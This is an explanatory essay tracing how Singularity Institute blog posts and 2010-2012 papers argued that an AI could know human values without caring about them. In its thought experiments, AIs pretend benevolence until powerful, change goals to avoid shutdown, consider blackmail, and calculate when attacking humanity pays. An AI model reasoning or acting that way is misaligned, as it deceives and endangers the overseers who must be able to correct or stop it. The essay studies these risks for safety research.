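# How Singularity Institute papers of 2010 to 2012 argued that an AI could know human values and not care about them

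## The claim and the blog posts it came from

The knowing-versus-caring gap is the claim that an AI can understand what people value or intend without being motivated to act on it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and decision theory, developed most of the argument for it in blog posts from 2007 to 2009. Between 2010 and 2012, he and other researchers at the Singularity Institute, the non-profit he had founded in 2000, restated the argument in conference papers and book chapters. The institute took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in January 2013.

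Suppose engineers want an AI to make people happy, but they give it the goal of making people smile because a camera can count smiles. At first the AI tells jokes and everyone is content. Then it becomes much better at learning, reads a few thousand psychology papers and its makers' emails, and works out that they meant happiness. It can now predict better than they can which plans would please them. If they asked it whether they would approve of surgery to fix every human face in a permanent grin, it could correctly answer no. But this knowledge gives it no reason to drop the surgery, because it still ranks outcomes by the number of smiles. Knowing what its makers meant is useful to it mainly for predicting when they will try to shut it down.

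A few standard terms make this easier to state exactly. A final goal is what an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is what it pursues because it helps with a final goal (Yudkowsky usually writes "terminal" for "final"). Smiles are the AI's final goal here. Pleasing the makers is instrumental, worth doing for as long as it brings in smiles. A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, with preferred outcomes getting higher numbers. An agent that maximises expected utility takes each action *a* open to it, multiplies the utility of every possible outcome *o* by the probability of that outcome given the action, adds up the products, and picks the action with the highest total:

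$$EU(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\,U(o)$$

Whatever the AI learns about its makers goes into *P*. If jokes are certain to bring a million smiles, and the surgery would bring a billion but has only a one in ten thousand chance of getting past the makers, the surgery is worth 100,000 expected smiles and the AI chooses jokes. If the AI has its own factories and a nine in ten chance of success, the surgery is worth 900 million expected smiles and the AI chooses that instead. Both estimates use accurate knowledge of human wishes, and *U* stays the same.

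Engineers could in principle write a different *U* that scores outcomes by how well they match what the makers meant. Every gain in understanding would then improve the AI's conduct. This is compatible with the gap, which means only that intelligence alone doesn't link understanding to motive.

### Three claims that readers confuse

There are three reasons an AI may not do what its makers want. The first is misunderstanding, where the AI does not grasp what they mean because it cannot tell a happy face from a paralysed one. The second is the knowing-versus-caring gap, where the AI understands them perfectly well but has no motive to comply. The third is the specification problem, where the makers cannot express what they mean in code, rules or examples, so any goal they install is the wrong one.

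More intelligence corrects misunderstanding, but it does not close the gap between knowing human values and caring about them. Nor does it directly solve the specification problem, where the fault lies in what the humans wrote. Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an entry on a reference site that Yudkowsky helped to start some years later, explains that the gap and the specification problem are independent of each other. Complexity of value is the claim that what people value cannot be reduced to one simple principle or a short specification. If that were false, and a page of code could capture everything worth wanting, intelligent machines with worthless goals would still be possible (this is roughly what Nick Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis in 2012), but avoiding them would take only that page of code. If value were complex but every sufficiently intelligent mind came to care about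 it, nobody would need to write anything down. The case for alarm requires both that value is complex and that an intelligent machine might not care about it, which is one reason people confuse the two claims.

### The posts of 2007 to 2009

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute, with money from Brian and Sabine Atkins, to bring about advanced AI sooner. He then came to fear what such an AI might do, and by 2005, when the institute began operating in Silicon Valley, it focused on the risks. His long design document *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) had already described the architecture of a "Friendly" AI, the institute's name for an advanced AI whose goals are designed to be good for people and to stay that way. His 2008 essay on AI and global risk, in an Oxford University Press volume, covered some of the same ground for academic readers. But he set out most of the reasoning behind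 both on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson.

One of the best known of these posts, Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (November 2007), is about an imaginary pocket time machine rather than an AI. The machine, called an Outcome Pump, keeps resetting the world until an outcome chosen by its owner comes about. The owner sits in a wheelchair outside a burning building with an elderly mother inside. The device can't take instructions in English, so the owner scans a photograph of the mother, lets the pattern-matcher pick out the rest of her body, and sets the machine to favour futures in which she is further from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and flings her body away at great speed. If the owner rules out explosions, the mother falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. Each new restriction still allows some other bad outcome,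 because the owner cares about much more than distance, including whether the mother lives, whether she escapes burns and terror, and even, a little, what happens to the family dog that ran for help.

Yudkowsky holds that all the judgments a person would make about such cases have a finite but long description, and that no wish shorter than the whole description is safe. This is only the specification problem, because the pump has no mind and so can neither misunderstand the wish nor understand it and not care. In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note at the top of the post, because people were citing it as proof that his institute once expected superintelligences to have trouble understanding human values. He calls that reading false and says the post is about how much one would have to get into an AI for it to *want* the right things. The story supports him, since a device that can't understand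 anything is a poor way to illustrate a claim about what superintelligences will fail to understand. Near the end of the post he says that a safe genie must share the wisher's values, but he doesn't consider a genie that knows those values and doesn't share them.

*Fake Utility Functions*, published that December, criticised people who believed they had found the one simple principle to program into a superintelligence. Yudkowsky took part of the blame. He had earlier called an AI's final goal its "supergoal", meaning the parent from which other goals descend, and some readers took this to mean "greatest goal" and went looking for one. Someone who wants the AI to maximise complexity, when asked what becomes of mothers' love for their children, might reply that the AI will see how complex the relationship is and encourage it. Yudkowsky answers that an AI really searching for complexity would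 go on to look for something more complex. The proposer already valued the love and worked back from it to the principle. He thought human beings have many such values, none derived from the others, and that leaving out a single one can be ruinous. For example, an AI that gave people everything they wanted except control over their own lives would produce one of the oldest dystopias in science fiction.

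This too is the specification problem, and Yudkowsky's addendum limits the post to it, but the comments range more widely. A later reader objects that the genie needs only one final goal, to interpret instructions correctly. That goal would lead it to adopt the instrumental goals of spotting ambiguities and asking questions, so nobody would have to load in all of morality beforehand. Another reader replies that "interpret correctly" hides a huge amount of complexity. One commenter grants that understanding moral language would not make an AI safe, because "an AI can understand something without being motivated to act on it".

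In that sentence, an anonymous commenter explicitly separates knowing what people want from being motivated to do it. This does not defeat the proposal, which stipulates the motive and expects the understanding to follow. But it is still unclear whether anyone can give an AI the goal "interpret instructions correctly" more reliably than the goal "get my mother out of the building". Yudkowsky's 2007 comment in the thread blurs the distinction a little. He tells a reader that spoken instructions would hardly make a powerful AI safe if it "did not already know what we wanted". He describes the problem as a lack of knowledge and does not mention motive.

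In June 2008, Yudkowsky's post *Ghosts in the Machine* answered an objection he says he heard constantly. Programmers can tell an AI to be Friendly, the objection goes, but an AI able to rewrite its own code will simply remove the constraint. Yudkowsky says this treats the AI as someone who receives orders, a ghost inside the computer that reads the program and decides whether to go along with it. He illustrates the mistake with stories from programming tutors. One student wrote comments in plain English in his Pascal code because he thought the computer needed them to understand what he wanted. Another wrote a program that printed its totals before calculating them, and thought the computer should put the steps in the right order because that order was obvious. Yudkowsky argues that the program is the AI, and that everything it does results from a chain of causes starting with its code and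 the data the code lets in.

The argument implies that an AI will not throw off good values out of natural selfishness, because there is no natural self underneath the code. By the same reasoning, it will not repair bad values out of natural decency. Later writers at the institute relied heavily on this second point, which is the one needed to explain how an AI could know human values and not care about them. However, the examples are of machines that understand nothing, and Yudkowsky's comment that the ghost will miss what is obvious to its makers also describes a failure to understand. A machine that learns can come to understand what is obvious to its makers, and Yudkowsky allows for this when he points out that Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, played better moves than its programmers could have written in. For a highly capable AI, the argument therefore supports only the narrower claim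 that if the AI comes to care about what its makers meant, something in its construction has to make it care.

Yudkowsky generalised the point nine days later in *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, which considers all the minds that a trillion bits could specify. A statement about every one of them has two to the trillionth power chances to be false, so for any argument there is probably a possible mind that rejects it. He also gives a mechanical example. Suppose a transistor in a mind outputs +3 volts when the mind accepts an argument. An engineer could build a nearly identical mind with a trapdoor under the transistor, through which a little grey man climbs out at the critical moment and sets the output to −3 volts. Physics allows this. Yudkowsky concludes that "compulsion is not a property of arguments" but of the minds that process them.

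Of the six posts, this post comes closest to stating the gap as a general principle, and he applies it to programming an AI. He thinks it is a mistake to believe you have found the one moral principle to program in, and a worse mistake to believe you need not program it because any AI must discover it unaided. He also mentions a gentler version of the second belief, the hope that an AI left free would become virtuous on its own, and says he held it himself in 1996.

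One commenter, a self-described moral realist at heart, still held this view, and asked why we shouldn't give an AI a great deal of knowledge about what humans think is right and wrong and let it figure out who is correct. Yudkowsky asked what code would be running while the AI made that judgment, and where the code had come from. The commenter answered that it might have been written by other code and shaped by data from the world, and that nobody could expect to read it in advance if the AI was to be smarter than its makers. This explains why the programmers might not foresee the AI's conclusions, but not why code written by other code should arrive at human morality.

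A bigger difficulty is that Yudkowsky's argument covers facts as well as values, as he says himself. After drawing four red balls and one white ball from a barrel, one reasoner gives the next ball a 5/7 chance of being red, while another, who uses the same rules of probability but starts from a strange assumption, gives it 2/7. So for any evidence, some possible mind will reject it. Yet nobody concludes from this that a superintelligence is likely to be wrong about barrels. By the same reasoning, the mere possibility of a mind that disagrees with us about morals is not enough to make us expect a superintelligence to disagree.

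The argument needs a reason why an AI would learn the facts but not come to share human values, and one later appeared on Arbital. Getting facts right has a simple core (prefer simpler hypotheses, and prefer those that fit the evidence), and an AI that acquires this core on some problems will apply it to others. According to Yudkowsky's side of the argument, morality has no such core. True beliefs also help an agent with almost any goal, whereas its makers' values help it only if it already has them. The argument is quite strong with this difference between facts and values, but without it Yudkowsky has shown only that an indifferent superintelligence is possible. How probable one is depends on how people build AIs.

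The smiling AI comes from an exchange between Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Bill Hibbard. In 2001, Hibbard proposed that simple machines should learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and that engineers should then hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines as their basic emotional values. Yudkowsky replied that such an AI would end up filling the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley-faces. Hibbard answered indignantly that any superintelligence would recognise expressions better than humans can, and that nobody should assume a version of his idea so poor that it couldn't make distinctions that are trivial for people.

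Hibbard assumes in his reply that an AI able to tell a smile from a molecular smiley-face would act on the difference. The obvious answer is that an AI could know the difference and not care about it, but most of Yudkowsky's reply in *Magical Categories*, from August 2008, argues instead that training examples don't settle which concept a machine will learn. A 256-by-256 black-and-white image has 65,536 pixels, so there are $2^{65{,}536}$ possible images and $2^{2^{65{,}536}}$ ways of dividing them into smiles and non-smiles. A huge number of those ways agree on any realistic set of labelled pictures, and some of them count the molecular faces as smiles.

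Yudkowsky also tells the story of an army neural network that learned to spot camouflaged tanks. It classified every held-back photograph correctly but did no better than chance in the Pentagon's tests, because the tank photographs had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny ones. He admits that he never traced a source for the story and that it may not be true, so it is only an illustration, but his point about the labels doesn't depend on it. People refuse to call a molecular face a smile because of what they want the future to be like, and the training pictures contain very little information about that.

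This is the specification problem with examples in place of rules, and Yudkowsky describes it as a problem of communication. It can look like misunderstanding, since the machine does learn the wrong concept. Near the end, though, he supposes for the sake of argument that the AI's concept of a smile matches Hibbard's exactly. While the AI is weak, he says, it will seem to work, because pleasing its programmers is the only way it can get smiles. Once it has its own advanced technology, it will take a face, wire it into a permanent smile and start making copies. This AI understands smiles correctly, and it must know a good deal about people to have pleased them for so long. The post gives this full example of the gap between knowing human values and caring about them, but never states the gap in general terms.

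In *Value is Fragile* (January 2009), Yudkowsky concludes that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless a goal system that inherits human morality reliably and in detail shapes it. Each of his examples removes one human value. Without boredom, the dislike of repetition, a mind with otherwise human values might replay one ideal experience until the end of time. A mind that wanted the feeling of discovery but did not care whether it had discovered anything would live in an endless pleasant delusion. Without the value of conscious experience, there may be nobody present to enjoy the results, although Yudkowsky isn't sure that this case is possible. Arbital later gave a numerical version, in which 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte description of a good life might secure none of its value rather than 95 per cent.

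Most of Yudkowsky's argument is about the difficulty of specifying human values, where even a near miss counts as failure. But he also addresses the gap between knowing those values and caring about them, by asking whether a superintelligence would notice that its utility function was wrong and rewrite it. He replies that human values "will not appear from nowhere" to overrule the utility function of an AI devoted to making paperclips. Such an AI would judge its utility function by that same function, and so would find nothing wrong with it.

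Yudkowsky asserts more in the post than he proves. He concedes that only some losses would be fatal, and his three or four examples do not show how common those are. He refers sceptical readers to about three quarters of everything he had written on the blog. Hanson, who had read all of it, commented that he still disagreed with the conclusion.

### From the blog to the conferences

That reference to three quarters of a blog suggests why the institute went looking for academic publishers. Yudkowsky thought that summarizing the supporting argument would take him more than a day, and he put it off. A philosopher who wanted to dispute the case in 2009 had no compact statement of it to cite, apart from the 2008 essay, and would have had to piece it together from posts about genies and little grey men. Critics were getting impatient too. In October 2010, users of LessWrong, the forum that had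 taken over Yudkowsky's posts, were discussing a piece in which the AI researcher Ben Goertzel rejected what he called the institute's "Scary Idea". Within days someone started a thread called "What I would like the SIAI to publish" (SIAI being the institute's initials), and a post in March 2011 discussed how the institute could get into mainstream cognitive science journals.

By 2012 the Singularity Institute had begun publishing through academic conferences and presses, as that year's *AI risk bibliography (draft)* shows. It had published its 2001 and 2004 documents itself. In 2009 Carl Shulman, Henrik Jonsson and Nick Tarleton published a paper in the proceedings of a computing and philosophy conference in Tokyo, and in October 2010 Shulman and Joshua Fox presented another at the conference's European counterpart in Munich. Yudkowsky's paper on complex values followed in the Springer proceedings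 of a 2011 conference on artificial general intelligence. By spring 2012 Luke Muehlhauser had two chapters forthcoming in a Springer collection, one with Louie Helm and one with Anna Salamon. There was now an audience for this work, as the philosopher David Chalmers had published a long analysis of the singularity in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* in 2010, and the journal's first issue of 2012 carried replies.

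## 2010: The first papers on intelligence without benevolence

The institute wrote its 2009 conference paper, *Machine Ethics and Superintelligence*, for researchers in machine ethics, the field that studies how to build machines that behave well. These researchers were mostly thinking about the next generation of robots, which would be more independent than the machines of the day but less so than people. Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009) point out that people develop such robots in small steps and keep them inside human society, and that both conditions simplify the problem. Neither has to hold for an AI whose abilities match or exceed a human's.

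Living in a society does a lot to keep people honest. In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, Joshua Fox and Shulman (2010) consider how a machine that had outgrown human society would behave. They conclude that greater intelligence and knowledge do not necessarily make an agent more benevolent. The paper was part of the Munich conference on the foundations and limits of man-machine interaction, whose proceedings, *ECAP10* (2010), also cover roboethics and the technological singularity.

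### Three routes to benevolence

Clever people tend to be kind, which is some reason to expect clever agents to be kind too. Mikael Elinder and Oscar Erixson later found a link between intelligence and prosocial behaviour in Swedish population registers, and higher income explained little or none of it, according to The Nature-Nurture-Nietzsche Newsletter's *Smarter People Are More Prosocial*. The newsletter suggests that intelligent people may learn moral norms faster, reason better about moral questions, see other people's points of view more clearly, and understand better what everyone gains by cooperating. The first three explanations depend on motives the person already has. A confidence trickster also sees other people's points of view clearly, and uses this to pick his victims. The fourth gives anybody a reason to cooperate, including the trickster, but only while cooperation benefits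 them most.

Fox and Shulman examine three routes by which intelligence might lead to benevolence. The agent may have direct instrumental motives to be kind, acquire a lasting benevolent disposition, or come to value human welfare for its own sake. They judge each route insufficient or unlikely in a highly intelligent AI, unless people design for it and the right conditions hold. Fox and other LessWrong users covered much of the same reasoning in the forum's wiki entry *Benevolence*, last revised in November 2012.

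People have instrumental motives for helping others. They may help because they expect something in return, because a good reputation brings future help, or because their society rewards cooperation and punishes misbehaviour. According to LessWrong's entry, these motives require roughly equal power, so an AI much more intelligent than people will not care about the rewards and punishments they can deliver. In *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, the transhumanist blogger Lincoln Cannon (2010) recounts a talk in which Fox illustrated this with the way people treat animals, particularly horses. A horse can throw its rider, but it can't sue its owner, damage his reputation or refuse to do business with him.

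Cannon objects that the animal rights movement is growing in influence, so the strong may come to treat the weak well. But the movement depends on people who already care about animals, so it is evidence about the third route and does not show that the first works for creatures without power. A better objection is that the reply moves too quickly from intelligence to power. A brilliant machine that relies on its makers for electricity has good reason to care about the rewards they offer. The reply therefore depends on the claim that great intelligence soon brings great power, which the institute argued for separately.

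The second route also starts from self-interest. People sometimes want to show that they are truly altruistic, and they can do this only to the extent that others can see their real motives. The surest way to convince others is then to be altruistic. So an agent might make itself kind for selfish reasons and stay kind after those reasons have gone, much as someone who learned politeness as a junior employee may still be polite as managing director. The wiki entry has no separate reply to this. A very powerful AI has nobody to impress, but it may have been weak at first, and a disposition from that period could last. This would require people to be able to tell a real disposition from a fake one, and the AI to believe that they could.

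On the third route, the agent comes to value benevolence for its own sake rather than as a means. The wiki's editors credit Immanuel Kant with describing this moral shift in humans. They think it unlikely in a sufficiently powerful AI, because an agent that replaces its goals generally becomes less likely to achieve its current ones. They cite Omohundro (2008), who argues in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have a drive to protect their goals from modification unless someone explicitly counteracts it. Like the paperclip-maker in *Value is Fragile*, the AI would judge any change to its goals by the goals it already has.

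### Agents whose goals can still change

This last reply works only for an agent whose goals are already settled. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010), the institute's short overview for newcomers, makes the same argument with a human example. Gandhi doesn't want to kill people, so if someone offers him a pill that he knows will make him want to, he will probably refuse it. Yudkowsky and colleagues infer that most utility functions should be stable in the same way, provided the AI can correctly predict the effects of changing itself. That condition excludes an AI that alters its goals by accident. Gandhi's own goals also had to develop before he would refuse the pill, and as a small boy he could hardly have checked every influence against his final goals and rejected those that didn't serve them.

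An AI that learns might be in a similar position for a while. Its goals might still be forming, or its programmers might still be changing them, and wanting to keep its goals would make no difference if it could not stop the programmers. Benevolence could develop in that period. The argument from stable goals gives no reason to think it won't, since it shows only that whatever goals the AI ends up with, good or bad, will tend to last. Fox and Shulman's conclusion still holds, because they allow that deliberate design could produce benevolence. But they need a separate reason to expect an AI to be indifferent to people if nobody has designed it to care.

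In his talk, Fox considered what final goals an AI might start with. An AI with a simple goal could consume things that people value while pursuing it. Cannon gives winning at chess or at war, making money and curing cancer as examples, and asks whether an AI that destroyed the conditions for its own success would be superintelligent. A superintelligent AI would presumably avoid doing that. But a chess-playing AI needs only something that counts as an opponent, which doesn't have to be a person, and an AI that wants as few cases of cancer as possible could achieve its goal with no patients at all.

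For complex goals, Fox asked his listeners to imagine all the ways of arranging the atoms in the universe, of which only a very narrow set lets people survive. A goal picked at random would therefore almost certainly be bad for us. This argument has the same weakness as Yudkowsky's argument from the space of possible minds, because nobody picks goals at random. Almost no arrangement of steel and cable is a working lift, but engineers can build lifts because they choose the arrangement deliberately. AI designers likewise have people in mind when they choose a goal. The specification problem is whether they can express what they want accurately enough.

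Even settled goals may be less stable than the argument requires. Cannon calls this part of Fox's case weak, because natural intelligences and existing computer programs already have competing goals and adjust their behaviour to context. But most of that adjustment is compatible with a fixed utility function. A person who wants both food and sleep can eat at noon and sleep at midnight without changing what they want.

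Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) raise the more serious problem that an AI might have an instrumental reason to change its final goals. In their opening story, worried programmers are thinking of turning off an AI that wants only paperclips. The AI considers promising to look after their welfare, but realises that it would break the promise once the danger had passed, and that the programmers would probably know this. So it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to the programmers' desires, because it expects to make more paperclips that way.

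Some invented numbers show how this can be rational. Suppose the AI would make 1,000 paperclips if the programmers left it running, but they can read its goals and have a 90 per cent chance of switching off a pure paperclip-maker. If it keeps its goals, it can expect to make 100 paperclips. If it adopts the mixed goal, they leave it on and it makes 500. Adopting the mixed goal is therefore the better choice by the AI's current goal. The usual argument for stable goals assumes that nobody else reacts to an agent's goals, but here the programmers do.

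Here the second route succeeds, and the AI ends up with benevolence as a final goal. But its understanding of the programmers does not make it care about them. It uses that understanding to predict that they will shut it down, and it changes its goal to avoid this. The case also requires programmers who can see at least part of the utility function. If they can't, pretending to have changed is easier than changing. Besides cooperation, Miller and colleagues list threatening other agents and engaging in blackmail among the abilities that such a change might improve. An AI could therefore just as well acquire a new final goal that makes it more frightening.

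Philosophers still dispute whether an agent could revise its final goals because it saw that they were wrong, and not because the change was useful to it. Leonard Dung, in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, reports Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon's observation that even humans can ask whether their goals are reasonable and morally defensible. This counts against a very simple picture of agents, but it is less clear that an AI that wants only paperclips could do the same. People who reconsider one goal usually do so because of other things they care about, and this AI cares about nothing else.

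Even a benevolent superintelligence might not be good for humans. In *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*, the philosopher David Pearce (2019) considers a machine with a godlike ability to take others' perspectives. He sees no more reason for it to favour humans than to favour one supposed human race over another, and he doubts that it would want meat-eating apes like us to exist in our present form.

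### When cooperation pays

If an AI cooperates only for instrumental reasons, people need to know how long those reasons will last. Shulman took this up in another 2010 paper, *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*. He accepts that a very powerful AI with no concern for people could come into conflict with them. His focus, though, is on AIs that might defeat humanity but can't be confident of it. These are less dangerous because an attack is less likely to succeed, and because they have less motive to attack when they could fail and cooperation offers them something.

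Write $U_S$ for the AI's utility if it attacks and succeeds, $U_F$ if it attacks and fails, and $U_C$ if it cooperates, and let $p$ be its chance of success. It does better by attacking when

$$p\,U_S + (1-p)\,U_F > U_C$$

which is the same as

$$p > \frac{U_C - U_F}{U_S - U_F}$$

Suppose two AIs have the same attitude to people, and each values a failed attack at 0 and a successful one at 100. An AI that expects 10 from cooperating will attack once its chance of success passes 10 per cent, but one that expects 90 will wait for a chance above 90 per cent.

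Shulman proposes raising the threshold if nobody can build a robustly safe AI, for example by building systems whose demands for resources are easy to satisfy. If an AI values resources in proportion to their amount and people offer it a thousandth of the world's, then $U_C$ is a thousandth of $U_S$, and an attack is worthwhile for the AI at any chance of success above 0.1 per cent. If the AI wants only one warehouse of paperclips, people can give it nearly everything it could gain by conquest.

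The other way is for people to commit themselves credibly to treating a potentially threatening AI so well that it would gain little more by conquest. This is harder in one respect with an AI that understands people, since it can recognise an empty promise, but such an AI can also trust a sincere one. In that case, its knowledge of human intentions improves its behaviour without changing its goals. The philosopher Will MacAskill has since made a related proposal in an interview with Robert Wiblin. He wants developers to make superintelligent systems very risk-averse and pay them for their work, and he wants institutions through which people can make credible contracts with them. Risk aversion should help because a risk-averse AI prefers a modest payment it can count on to a gamble for everything.

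There is still a threshold of confidence above which the AI should attack. Suppose the warehouse AI believes there is a 1 per cent chance that people will break their word and take the paperclips away. Cooperation then gives it, on average, 99 per cent of what it wants, so if it ever becomes more than 99 per cent sure of winning, it should attack to make the warehouse safe. Small demands and kept promises may lead to a long period of cooperation, but they only protect against an AI that is still uncertain of winning.

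### What the overview for newcomers left out

The 2010 overview is a few pages long, and its seven contributors say at the start that they are interested in "rational analyses of AI risks, not storytelling". It accordingly drops most of the blog's imaginary examples, including the genies, the molecular smiley-faces, the paperclips and the little grey man under the transistor. It keeps Gandhi and his pill, and it cites no blog posts.

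The wording also became more cautious. In his 2008 essay Yudkowsky had written that the AI neither hates nor loves you, but that you consist of atoms it can use for something else. The overview says that human survival requires scarce resources for which AIs "may have other uses". It adds that superintelligent AIs *could* harvest all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy, and that human survival would become unlikely *if* they found uses for it that served their goals better than supporting human life. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky had stated what the AI would do without such conditions. The overview puts conditions on what an AI would want and what it could do to get it, but still states unconditionally that many AIs "will converge" on maximising some goal, a claim it takes from Omohundro.

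The contributors call human values extremely complicated and say that people can't see this complexity by looking inward, but they don't say that leaving out a single value could ruin the future. They mention the enormous space of possible minds, but not the argument that no moral reasoning could persuade all of them. They also never state that an AI could know human values without caring about them. They come closest when they warn that unsafe AIs might imitate benevolence until they were powerful, because being destroyed would prevent them from achieving their goals. An AI that can do this must know fairly well what people want from it.

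A reader has to combine two of the overview's points to see the gap between knowing human values and caring about them. The first, which is also the lesson of *Ghosts in the Machine*, is that the task is to select an AI that *prefers* to be Friendly, and that adding a conscience module to restrain an AI against its own preferences is the wrong approach. The second is that an AI might learn human values by observing people, asking them questions and scanning their brains, instead of starting with a fixed list of commands. A newcomer who read only the second point could conclude that the trouble with AI is mainly ignorance of those values.

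The contributors believe that engineers may be able to make strong guarantees about what an AI is trying to do, even though they can't guarantee that it will succeed. Nobody could prove by inspecting Deep Blue that it would beat Garry Kasparov, but an inspection might show that it searched for winning positions and not losing ones. Such guarantees matter because a self-improving AI may need to make a million changes to its code without one disaster. Deep Blue is a favourable example, though, because its programmers had written its goal down. It is much less obvious where to look for the goal of a machine that learned what a smile is from labelled photographs.

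### A goal that refers to people's wishes

The overview ends its summary of Friendly AI by suggesting that programmers could perhaps tell an AI to do what we would have told it to do if we knew everything it knows, could think as fast as it does, and could reflect on and change ourselves as it can. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Tarleton 2010) develops this remedy for specialists in machine ethics, following a proposal that Yudkowsky (2004) published under the same title. A person's extrapolated volition is what they would want if they knew more and had thought about it further, and the coherent part is what different people's extrapolated wants have in common.

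Tarleton contrasts this with programming in a particular moral theory, which he thinks would raise many philosophical problems and some immediate ethical ones. Utilitarian programmers would be imposing utilitarianism on everyone else, and if the theory were wrong, the AI would carry out its mistakes very efficiently. He proposes instead building a system that discovers which goals people would, on reflection, want such machines to have.

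The smiling AI's knowledge of its makers affected only the probabilities it assigned to outcomes. An AI with Tarleton's goal would also use that knowledge to rank outcomes, because it ranks them by what people would want on reflection, which it has to find out. Once it realised that people would hate a world of permanent grins, it would rank that world last. This works only if the engineers succeeded in giving it that goal.

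Yudkowsky and colleagues propose extrapolating people's values instead of copying what they say they want today, because explicit moral values change. They remark that an AI programmed with the explicit values of 1800 might now be fighting to re-establish slavery. They compare their alternative to John Rawls's reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and their judgments until the two agree. The slavery example assumes that the slave-owners of 1800 would have become abolitionists if they had known more and thought longer. This is plausible, since many people did change their minds, but it may not be true of every disagreement.

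The LessWrong wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* includes the objection that human values may not converge. According to Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, nearly all people might agree, after extrapolation, that they don't want to become paperclips, while still disagreeing about the best pizza topping. Most of the questions that people fight over fall between those two cases. *AI risk bibliography (draft)* records that Ben Goertzel, the critic of the "Scary Idea", published a rival plan called coherent aggregated volition in March 2010.

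Yudkowsky warned at the start of the 2004 document that it would soon be out of date, then added that this had taken two days. According to the LessWrong wiki, he complained that he had mixed up the process an AI should start from when working out its goals with the kind of world that would be pleasant to live in. In 2010, Tarleton still found parts of the proposal underspecified. Arbital describes it as a target for a project's second AI at the earliest, because it is too complicated for a first attempt. Muehlhauser and Helm nonetheless recommended a closely related proposal in 2012.

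A harder problem is that the engineers still have to specify what they mean. They can't simply tell an AI to compute what is right, according to Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*. They have to give it a question it can compute, and "right" is only a word. The philosopher Michael Prinzing later proposed instructing an AI to love humanity, but "love" seems to pose the same difficulty. For coherent extrapolated volition, someone has to define whose wishes count, what it means to know more, and how long the imagined reflection lasts. If the reflection runs too long, the imagined people could come to want things that would horrify the real ones. The AI may understand perfectly well that its makers never intended this, but it would have no more reason to correct the mistake than the smiling AI had to drop the surgery.

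## 2011: The argument that an AI has no self apart from its program

Yudkowsky wrote *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011) for readers who doubted the need for the extensive work of defining what people would want on reflection. He had met two common reactions to the problem of Friendly AI. Some people propose a simple design and think it is enough. Others reply that "constraining" our creations is undesirable or unnecessary. Yudkowsky tells both groups that the problem seems solvable, "but not simply or trivially so".

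He had tried out the case that January in Oxford, in a talk called "Friendly AI: Why It's Not That Simple", at a conference held by the Future of Humanity Institute, the research centre that Bostrom directed. The programme lists him a few hours after Bostrom, who spoke on how to control a superintelligence, and Demis Hassabis, the neuroscientist who now runs Google DeepMind. The written version appeared in August at the fourth conference on artificial general intelligence, in Mountain View, California. Daniel Dewey's *Learning what to value* (2011), a more mathematical treatment of part of the same problem, appeared at the same conference.

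### Two versions of one paper

Springer printed only six pages, with a note sending readers to a longer paper on the institute's website, *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*. In its abstract, Yudkowsky explains why people don't notice how complex their own idea of a good outcome is. When they imagine what an AI might do, they search only among actions they would value themselves, and they think as if a humanlike ghost in the machine would interpret the code. He also predicts that a future that inherits nothing from human values will be worthless, even to AI researchers who regard their own values as cosmopolitan and not tied to humanity.

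He leaves both the explanation and the prediction out of the Springer abstract, where he recommends that an AI learn human values in detail and use them as the starting point for further reflection.

Yudkowsky's earlier blog posts were very different in tone from the Springer paper. In *Magical Categories*, he quoted Hibbard's plan for machines that would learn to value human smiles and added, "So… um… what could possibly go wrong". In *Value is Fragile*, he told sceptics to read most of what he had written. The Springer paper has nine references, none of them by him. They include an ethics textbook from 1973, Omohundro's paper on AI drives, and Tarleton's account of coherent extrapolated volition. The paper also gives a citation for its joke about student programmers.

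One early reader remarked that the paper was mostly things they had heard before, though useful to have in one place. The remark was fair, since the student programmers come from *Ghosts in the Machine*, the smiling faces from *Magical Categories*, and the worry about losing a single value from *Value is Fragile*. But the paper put these arguments into six pages of a published volume, where researchers who had never looked at the blog could read and dispute them.

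Another reader thought Yudkowsky was attacking a straw man, because nobody still believed that a trivial goal would be enough, and even Hibbard had something complicated in mind when he wrote about keeping people happy. Hibbard no doubt did, but his machine would have contained only what its training put there. Yudkowsky's complaint was that people keep forgetting the difference between what a designer has in mind and what the machine contains.

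### The program and its imagined reader

The paper cites Computer Stupidities, a website that collects stories about computer users and programmers. In one story from *Ghosts in the Machine*, a student in a beginners' BASIC course has to write a program that adjusts an oatmeal cookie recipe for the number of people eating. The program won't run. Its first lines are instructions to preheat the oven to 350, combine all the ingredients in a large mixing bowl, and mix until smooth.

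A computer carries out instructions, and what an instruction does depends on the language and the machine, not on what its author intended. An AI could notice that its code differs from what its programmers meant, and correct it, only if its program included a part that does this. A programmer or a training process would have to produce that part.

A cook understands a recipe and wants the cookies to turn out well. BASIC does neither, so the story alone can't distinguish misunderstanding a person's wishes from understanding them and not caring. The argument about code applies to both, because a machine that fully understood the student's wishes would still need something in its program to make it bake.

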